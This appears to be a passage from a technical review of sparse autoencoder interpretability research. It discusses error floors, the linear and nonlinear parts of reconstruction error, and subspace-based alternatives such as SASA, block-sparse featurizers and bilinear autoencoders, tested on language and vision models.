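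The widest SAEs matter most for estimating a floor on the error but are the least fully trained. Google DeepMind trained the SAEs with a million latents on 16 billion tokens, about a quarter of what Zaher and colleagues estimate they would need to match the training of the smallest. Insufficient training would make the error level off at large widths even if there were no floor. Zaher and colleagues also removed 19 of 212 data points before fitting, mostly at the two largest widths, because the error rose with width or its decline sped up. Both patterns contradict the formula, so removing these points makes a floor look somewhat better supported than it is.

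A sum of two power laws, one of them very slow, would look similar over this range. The formula with a floor scored better than this sum and two other alternatives at five of the six layers, on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. However, this comparison can't distinguish a constant from a term that declines slowly.

### Transfer between the two models

The conference abstract of *The Geometric Wall* also claims that coefficients learned on one model predict the exponents of the other, calling this evidence of "a transferable geometric law". The latest abstract omits this claim, but the result is still in an appendix. The coefficients from the 2B model explain 92% to 94% of the variation in the 9B model's exponents, depending on which measures the regression includes, and those from the 9B model explain 97% to 98% of the variation in the 2B model's. In each case, a regression fitted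 directly to the second model would explain at most one percentage point more.

The finding holds, but it is too narrow to call a "law" because it covers only two models from one family, with SAEs that the same team trained in the same way. If geometry and α change similarly across the layers of both models, the coefficients would transfer between them even if geometry doesn't determine α. A test on Llama or Mistral would be more informative.

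### The part of the error that stays constant

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated the floor on reconstruction error by studying the errors themselves. They use "dark matter" to mean whatever an SAE fails to explain. For each SAE, they fitted the linear map that best predicts the error vector x − x̂ from the activation vector x. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

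The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, with lower values for wider SAEs. One reason the errors are predictable is that when an SAE has no latent for a feature, the error contains that feature's whole contribution, which a linear map can often predict from x. This part of the error is smaller in wider SAEs because they learn more features.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the total variance as SAE width increased, provided the number of active latents was about the same. At the other four showcase layers, it fell somewhat with width, although these layers had fewer SAEs to compare.

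The nonlinear error isn't the same as the floor B. When Engels, Smith and Tegmark fitted a power law with a floor to the total error at layer 20, the floor was higher than the nonlinear error. Some linear error would therefore remain even in a very wide SAE. To explain this, they modelled the activation vector as a sum of sparse features plus a dense remainder, which leads to

x − x̂ = (features without a latent) + Dense(x) + Introduced(x)

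Dense(x) is anything in the activations that has no sparse, low-dimensional description, such as noise. Introduced(x) is the error the SAE makes on features it has learned. The researchers suspect that the first two terms produce most of the linear error and Introduced(x) most of the nonlinear error.

They checked this on data where they knew the size of both terms. They ran an SAE on its own reconstructions, adding noise to the input to imitate Dense(x) and to the output to imitate Introduced(x). Their estimates of the two terms correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise. But the method failed on sums of random directions, so it relies on real features resembling the SAE's decoder directions.

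### Could manifolds produce the nonlinear error?

A coarsely tiled manifold would produce error of this kind. If a circle has eight evenly spaced decoder directions and the SAE uses only the nearest one, a linear map can predict only about 5% of the resulting error, because points on either side of a decoder direction have errors in opposite directions, and this pattern repeats eight times around the circle. If the SAE had no latents for the circle, the error would be the circle itself, and a linear map could predict it perfectly.

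A manifold can explain a constant error only if its tiling also stops improving. On the circle, going from 8 to 24 latents removes nearly nine tenths of the error, so finer tiling would make the nonlinear error fall quickly. The error would stay about constant if the SAE used a fixed number of latents for the manifold at every width, as the dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to do for character counts. It would also look constant if the manifold had so many dimensions that even thousands of extra latents barely reduced the gaps. The first possibility is harmless for other features, but the second could waste latents. We can't distinguish them using the total nonlinear error.

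If a common manifold took latents away from rarer features and left them with none, as in the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, those features would appear mainly as linear error. A constant nonlinear error is therefore not evidence of this competition for latents. A linear error that fell unusually slowly with width would be more relevant, though dense noise could also cause it.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark also tested whether a better encoder would reduce the error. They kept the decoder directions of the layer 20 SAEs and chose the activations with gradient pursuit, a search that picks latents one at a time for each input. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. This is consistent with gaps in a tiled manifold, because no encoder can use a decoder direction that doesn't exist. The remaining error could also come from many overlapping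 features that k latents can't separate.

A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear error is unlikely to be pure noise.

One could test the tiling explanation directly on a known manifold, such as that of years, by projecting the nonlinear error for year tokens onto the subspace containing the manifold. If tiling is responsible, the error should be small for years close to a decoder direction and larger for years between two directions, and this pattern should change as wider SAEs add latents in the gaps.

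## Autoencoders whose units are subspaces

An SAE may cover a circle with many latents because each latent has only one direction. If so, a unit with two directions could represent the whole circle, and no cluster of similar decoder directions would form. Several research groups have built autoencoders on this idea, and their units capture more of a feature than single latents do, but some features are still split between units. In GPT-2, one of these autoencoders preserves the model's predictions less well than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active directions.

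### Groups of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi designed their subspace-aware SAE, SASA, to remove the incentives to split that their theorems describe. It divides its decoder directions into K groups of r directions each and processes an activation vector x in three steps:

1. For each group j, the encoder computes r numbers, pⱼ = Eⱼx, which can be positive or negative.
2. It keeps the s groups whose pⱼ has the greatest length and sets the others to zero.
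3. Each remaining group adds Dⱼpⱼ to the reconstruction, where the columns of Dⱼ are the group's decoder directions.

Activating a group counts the same toward sparsity whether it uses one of its directions or all of them. Because the coefficients within a group can be negative, a circle needs only two directions instead of four.

Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ ‖DⱼEⱼ‖∗

The matrix DⱼEⱼ maps x to the group's contribution. Its nuclear norm, written ‖·‖∗, is the sum of its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix's rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Penalizing the nuclear norm pushes small singular values to zero, just as an L1 penalty pushes small activations to zero, so a group should keep only the directions needed to represent its feature.

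Splitting a feature between two groups also increases the penalty. If each group handled half of a circle, both would still need two directions, because each half varies along both axes. The total penalty would be roughly twice that of a single group. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that one group is optimal for a feature spread evenly over a sphere, provided that only one group can be active and λ is small enough. The proof doesn't extend to inputs that contain several features.

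The penalty only partly adjusts a group's rank to the dimension of its feature. On synthetic features with one to eight dimensions, the researchers gave each group ten directions and counted how many singular values were needed to reach 90% of the sum of their squares. The penalty lowered this count from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features and from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones. A group's rank therefore overstates the dimension of a low-dimensional feature.

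### Twelve latents or two groups for the months

To see how SASA represents a known ring, Dalili and Mahdavi trained it on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with 4,096 groups of eight directions and ten groups active per token. They compared it with the SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained on the same layer. They selected the units from each autoencoder that were active on at least 20% of the occurrences of at least one month name and on fewer than 1% of background tokens. This left 77 latents from the SAE and 8 groups from SASA.

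They then took points on the ring of months and found which unit contributed most in the direction of each point. In the SAE, 12 latents each dominated part of the ring, compared with two groups in SASA. On month names, the 12 latents accounted for 28% of the activity of the 77 selected latents, and the two groups accounted for 67% of the activity of the eight selected groups.

These percentages are only roughly comparable, because one sums activations and the other sums the lengths of the groups' codes. The two groups also contain 16 decoder directions, more than the 12 latents. SASA collects the months into fewer units here, which makes them easier to find, but the example doesn't show that it needs fewer directions to represent them.

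Mistral uses the subspace of the group that best detects month names. On prompts that repeated a sentence and stopped just before its month, the model gave month names a total probability of 86.1%. Removing the activation vector's component in that subspace at the earlier month lowered the probability to 40.9%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Because the experiment measured only the total probability of month names, it doesn't test whether moving around the ring inside the group changes which month the model names.

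### Absorption and prediction in GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three kinds of ordinary SAE for GPT-2 on the same 300 million tokens. Each had 24,576 decoder directions, with 120 active per token. In SASA, the 120 active directions came from 20 groups of six.

| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
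| Concept-family absorption | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Predictions preserved | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

First-letter absorption measures how much of the information about a word's first letter comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter. The second row extends the test to ten families of concepts, including weekdays, months, countries and colours. "Predictions preserved" compares the model's next-token loss before and after replacing its activations with the reconstructions. A score of 0% means the loss is as high as it would be if the activations were replaced with zeros. The last row measures how well a language model's written description of a unit predicts when the unit is active.

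SASA improves more consistently on concept families than on first letters. Across three widths and three sparsity levels, it had the lowest average family absorption in all nine settings, although one was almost a tie. It had the lowest average first-letter absorption in only four.

Part of the advantage on families may come from how the test scores units. It treats a whole SASA group as one unit, so a group with a general weekday direction and a separate Tuesday direction doesn't count as absorption. In an ordinary SAE, the same two directions would belong to different latents and could count. Reducing the groups from six directions to two raised family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the rate for the best ordinary SAE. This could be because larger groups keep features whole, as intended, but it could also be because larger units are scored more leniently.

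The researchers next tested whether units that detect a family, such as weekdays, also identify the member, such as Tuesday. A classifier identified the member with 86.2% accuracy from one SASA group and 68.9% accuracy from up to six latents of BatchTopK, the best ordinary SAE. The classifier could use only units that were active on at least half of the family's examples. This excludes latents that respond only to Tuesday, which are the kind that tiling or splitting by day produces. The result therefore shows that SASA's family-wide units carry more detail than those of an ordinary SAE, but it doesn't show that the ordinary SAE lacks the information.

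In Mistral 7B, first-letter absorption was 66.1% for the existing SAE and 25.9% for SASA. The existing SAE had twice as many decoder directions as SASA and about 285 active latents per token, compared with 80 active directions for SASA. In the GPT-2 experiments, absorption mostly rose with the number of active latents (the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues reported), so the difference in sparsity may explain part of the gap.

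### The cost in reconstruction

SASA's shortfall from perfect predictions for GPT-2 is three to four times as large as the others', although its score of 98.7% looks close to theirs. A group uses six active directions even when the feature it represents needs only one.

Experiments with 12,288 directions allow a comparison at nearly equal quality instead of equal sparsity. Dalili and Mahdavi report the figures below but don't compare them directly.

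| Autoencoder | Active directions | Predictions preserved | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Member prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 60 | 99.2% | 11.0% | 43.4% | 66.1% |
| BatchTopK | 60 | 99.3% | 18.5% | 48.1% | 56.0% |
| Matryoshka | 60 | 99.2% | 15.3% | 45.9% | 59.9% |
| SASA | 240 | 99.3% | 14.8% | 36.6% | 68.0% |

SASA needs about four times as many active directions as TopK to preserve predictions equally well, and most of its advantage disappears when the two are compared on that basis. Its family absorption is still lower than TopK's, but by less than the variation between training runs. The right comparison depends on whether a user wants few active directions or few active groups. SASA has only 40 active groups here, so it is still the sparser autoencoder when groups are counted.

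### Do the groups still form clusters?

If single directions were the only cause of clustering, the subspaces of different groups should be nearly perpendicular. Dalili and Mahdavi checked the 500 most active of 2,048 groups in one GPT-2 model. For each pair, they took the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The median was 0.131, about what random subspaces of four to six dimensions would give, and 0.16% of pairs were above 0.5.

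That percentage is small, but it amounts to about 200 of the 124,750 pairs, or an average of 0.8 close partners per group. A few crowded regions could account for most of these pairs, or many groups could have one partner each. Nearest-neighbour similarities would distinguish these cases. Measuring how much clustering the groups remove would also require the same figure for ordinary SAEs.

Groups can also combine what seem to be separate features. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions. Another responds to sports, championships and awards, which form three clusters. Six dimensions have room for three circles in perpendicular planes, so a group doesn't necessarily correspond to a single manifold.

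### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues developed a similar design, the block-sparse featurizer, for vision models. They adopt the sum-of-manifolds model of Bhalla and colleagues and add the assumption that each manifold lies in its own flat subspace of b dimensions. If a feature is present with probability π, its position is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V, and the noise has variance σ², then the most probable explanation of x minimises

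½‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² ln(V(1 − π)/π)

A block is therefore worth activating only if it reduces the error term by more than λ, and λ is higher for rarer features. The penalty doesn't depend on where a point lies inside the subspace or on which axes describe it. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations:

- The vanilla version keeps the k blocks with the longest codes. It is essentially SASA without the nuclear-norm penalty.
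- The Grassmannian version selects blocks the same way, but makes the directions in each block perpendicular and uses the transpose of the decoder as the encoder.
- The Group Lasso version shortens every block's code by a fixed amount and sets codes shorter than that to zero, so the number of active blocks can vary.

On sums of synthetic manifolds, a single block explained 93% to 97% of the variance in its feature's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. If the SAE was scored using one latent per feature, much of this gap is unavoidable, because a single direction explains at most half the variance of a circle.

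Fel and colleagues also adapted SMixAE, an existing method whose units have several dimensions but allow only non-negative coordinates. They allowed negative values and selected blocks by length, which raised its score from 0.71 to 0.85. Evidently, a unit needs both several directions and an encoder that can reach the whole subspace they span.

For real activations, the researchers compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. The total includes the list of active units, their values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Suppose each block has four directions and 16 of 4,096 blocks are active. Listing the active blocks takes about 148 bits, while listing 64 active latents out of 16,384 takes about 600.

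On DINOv3, a vision model, descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per block. This count treats all combinations of SAE latents as equally likely. If certain latents usually activate together, a better code could list them in fewer bits, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of blocks.

Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the blocks use and found an average of about three even when each block had 16. Their measure, stable rank, divides the total variance by the variance along the strongest direction, so it gives little weight to weaker directions.

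In InceptionV1, earlier work had found neurons and SAE latents that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. A single 16-dimensional block was active at every orientation, and its values formed a closed loop. A wave with one cycle per turn accounted for 59% of the variance, a wave with two cycles for 18%, and a wave with three for 12%. Together these waves take up six dimensions, but if each is spread evenly over its two dimensions, the stable rank is only about 3.4.

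This loop ripples much like the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also gives one example of tiling in InceptionV1, where Michaud and colleagues couldn't tell whether close decoder directions came from a manifold or from duplicates, but it doesn't show how common tiling is in the layer they studied.

### Features that split across two blocks

Block-sparse featurizers sometimes split a manifold across blocks. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, from August 2026, trained the Grassmannian version on 300,000 synthetic activation vectors in 128 dimensions. Each vector was the sum of four features, drawn from 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds. The featurizer had 256 blocks of three directions each, and four blocks could be active at once. It therefore had two blocks per feature, one active block for each feature present, and enough directions in a block for any of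 the manifolds.

Even so, some features needed two blocks before the reconstruction explained 80% of their variance. In ten training runs with different random seeds, a feature either needed one or two blocks or wasn't recovered even with eight. Line segments, spheres, helices and tori usually needed one, while the results for other shapes varied from run to run. Each feature needed only one block in at least one run, so none of the shapes makes splitting across blocks inevitable.

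The analysis followed 83 split pairs through training. Both blocks in a pair began responding to the same feature around the third pass through the data. Their subspaces then became more similar, reaching about twice the overlap of random pairs, and later separated until they were nearly perpendicular. By the end, each block reconstructed a different part of the manifold's variation, so removing either would have increased the error.

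Several possible causes didn't account for the splits:

- Splitting continued with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, including the case with exactly one block per feature.
- Allowing six or eight active blocks made the results worse. At eight, every feature split.
- Features split in much the same way whether they occurred independently or tended to occur together.
- Neither an auxiliary loss for inactive units nor a gradual change in k during training contributed significantly.

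Overlap between the features themselves remains a possible cause. The 64 segments need one dimension each and the 64 curved manifolds need at least two each, so together they need at least 192 dimensions in a space that has 128. The analysis didn't vary that total and used only the Grassmannian version. The original study reported better recovery for synthetic manifolds.

These splits would be harder to detect from decoder directions than ordinary tiling, because the two blocks have a cosine similarity near zero. Finding no clusters among blocks is therefore weak evidence that each feature has only one block.

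The analysis proposes a different selection rule, Tournament Top-K. After an initial period of training, the rule considers blocks in order of strength and skips any whose subspace overlaps too much with that of a block already selected. If the overlap between two blocks later becomes large, the one that has won more of these contests permanently takes priority. On data with correlated features, the rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

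### An independent comparison with ordinary SAEs

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by researchers outside the team that invented these featurizers, also compares the original block design with a TopK SAE that has the same number of parameters. The researchers measured how much of each feature's variance one unit recovered. They then grouped the SAE's latents by their activity, using an approach similar to that of Bhalla and colleagues, and repeated the test.

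| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, best grouping after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping latents closed about 70% of the gap when features occurred independently and 56% when they were correlated. Much of the apparent failure to represent manifolds therefore comes from not labeling which latents belong together. Blocks still did better, but the data matched the assumptions behind them almost perfectly, and the comparison didn't include a language model. The comparisons on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B come from SASA's own developers.

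The same researchers also trained block-sparse featurizers on two real vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, with less tidy results. They report that most features were split among several blocks, and that they had to remove those blocks together to see an effect. They give few details of this experiment.

### Bilinear autoencoders

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, avoid choosing a block size by changing what a latent computes. Each of their latents multiplies two weighted sums of the activation vector:

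z = (l · x)(r · x)

The autoencoder reconstructs all pairwise products of x's coordinates instead of x itself. A vector of 4,096 numbers has almost 17 million such products, but calculating the loss doesn't require writing them out.

Sums of these latents can describe curved regions. For example, if w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, (w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)² is the squared length of x's projection onto the plane they span. This value is the same everywhere on a circle centered at the origin of that plane, so one combined latent could respond equally to every day of the week. Identifying the day would then require the position of the projection in the plane, because the latent's value doesn't distinguish between days.

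Dooms and Gauderis's main result is a set of examples. They found subspaces using only the autoencoder's weights, then projected activations onto them to see the shapes. In one subspace, the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and in another, different senses of "new" formed a triangle. These examples show that the method can find candidate manifolds without labels, but not how many manifolds it finds or misses.

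A later version, described in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), builds each latent from several squared projections and learns which ones to combine. The paper reports that these composite latents reduce reconstruction error in language models, and that autoencoders with different geometric assumptions recover the same subspace of activations even though their individual latents differ. This resembles the finding that different SAEs in Llama represent a concept similarly with different latents.

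Pairwise products don't change when x becomes −x, so an isolated quadratic latent can't separate opposite points. If a ring of months were centred on the origin and nothing else were active, January and July would have identical products. A shared month component that stays constant around the ring would distinguish them, because its products with the ring's coordinates change sign between opposite months. In real activations, other active features may help too.

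### A flat subspace for a curved feature

The three designs leave different choices to the researcher:

| Method | Fixed before training | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SASA | Number and maximum size of groups, and how many are active | Needs about four times as many active directions as ordinary SAEs to preserve GPT-2's predictions equally well |
| Block-sparse featurizer | Number and size of blocks, and usually how many are active | Improves as blocks get larger, so accuracy alone can't determine the best size |
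| Bilinear autoencoder | Number of latents and the use of quadratic functions | Its error on products isn't directly comparable with an SAE's error on x |

Choosing the size of each subspace is difficult. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* tried mixing blocks with one, two and three directions, so that each feature could be represented by a block of matching dimension. Under ordinary selection, the three-dimensional blocks had longer codes and were selected too often. Dividing by the expected length favoured one-dimensional blocks, and two other selection rules also failed. SASA's nuclear-norm penalty worked better but still left about four dimensions for features that needed one.

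If blocks are too small, even a simple curve can be split across several of them. The squared length of the idealised five-dimensional loop is divided equally among its dimensions, so a block with three directions can capture at most 60% of that squared length. Block size therefore has to match the embedding dimension rather than the intrinsic dimension.

A large enough block avoids that problem, but its subspace contains more than the curve. The plane of the weekday ring also contains the ring's centre and every point outside the ring, and a block can reconstruct those points just as well. The learned subspace doesn't specify where the days lie or in what order. To steer an image generator with blocks, Fel and colleagues had to fit a separate curved grid to the points inside a block so that they could move through regions the model normally uses.

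A flat subspace can be the right unit for reconstructing a curved feature if few other features share its dimensions, but it is only a starting point for describing the feature. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language less well than images, because features in language may be hierarchical or change over time. For instance, a year's decade and final digit might be better described as separate features that occur together than as positions in one block.
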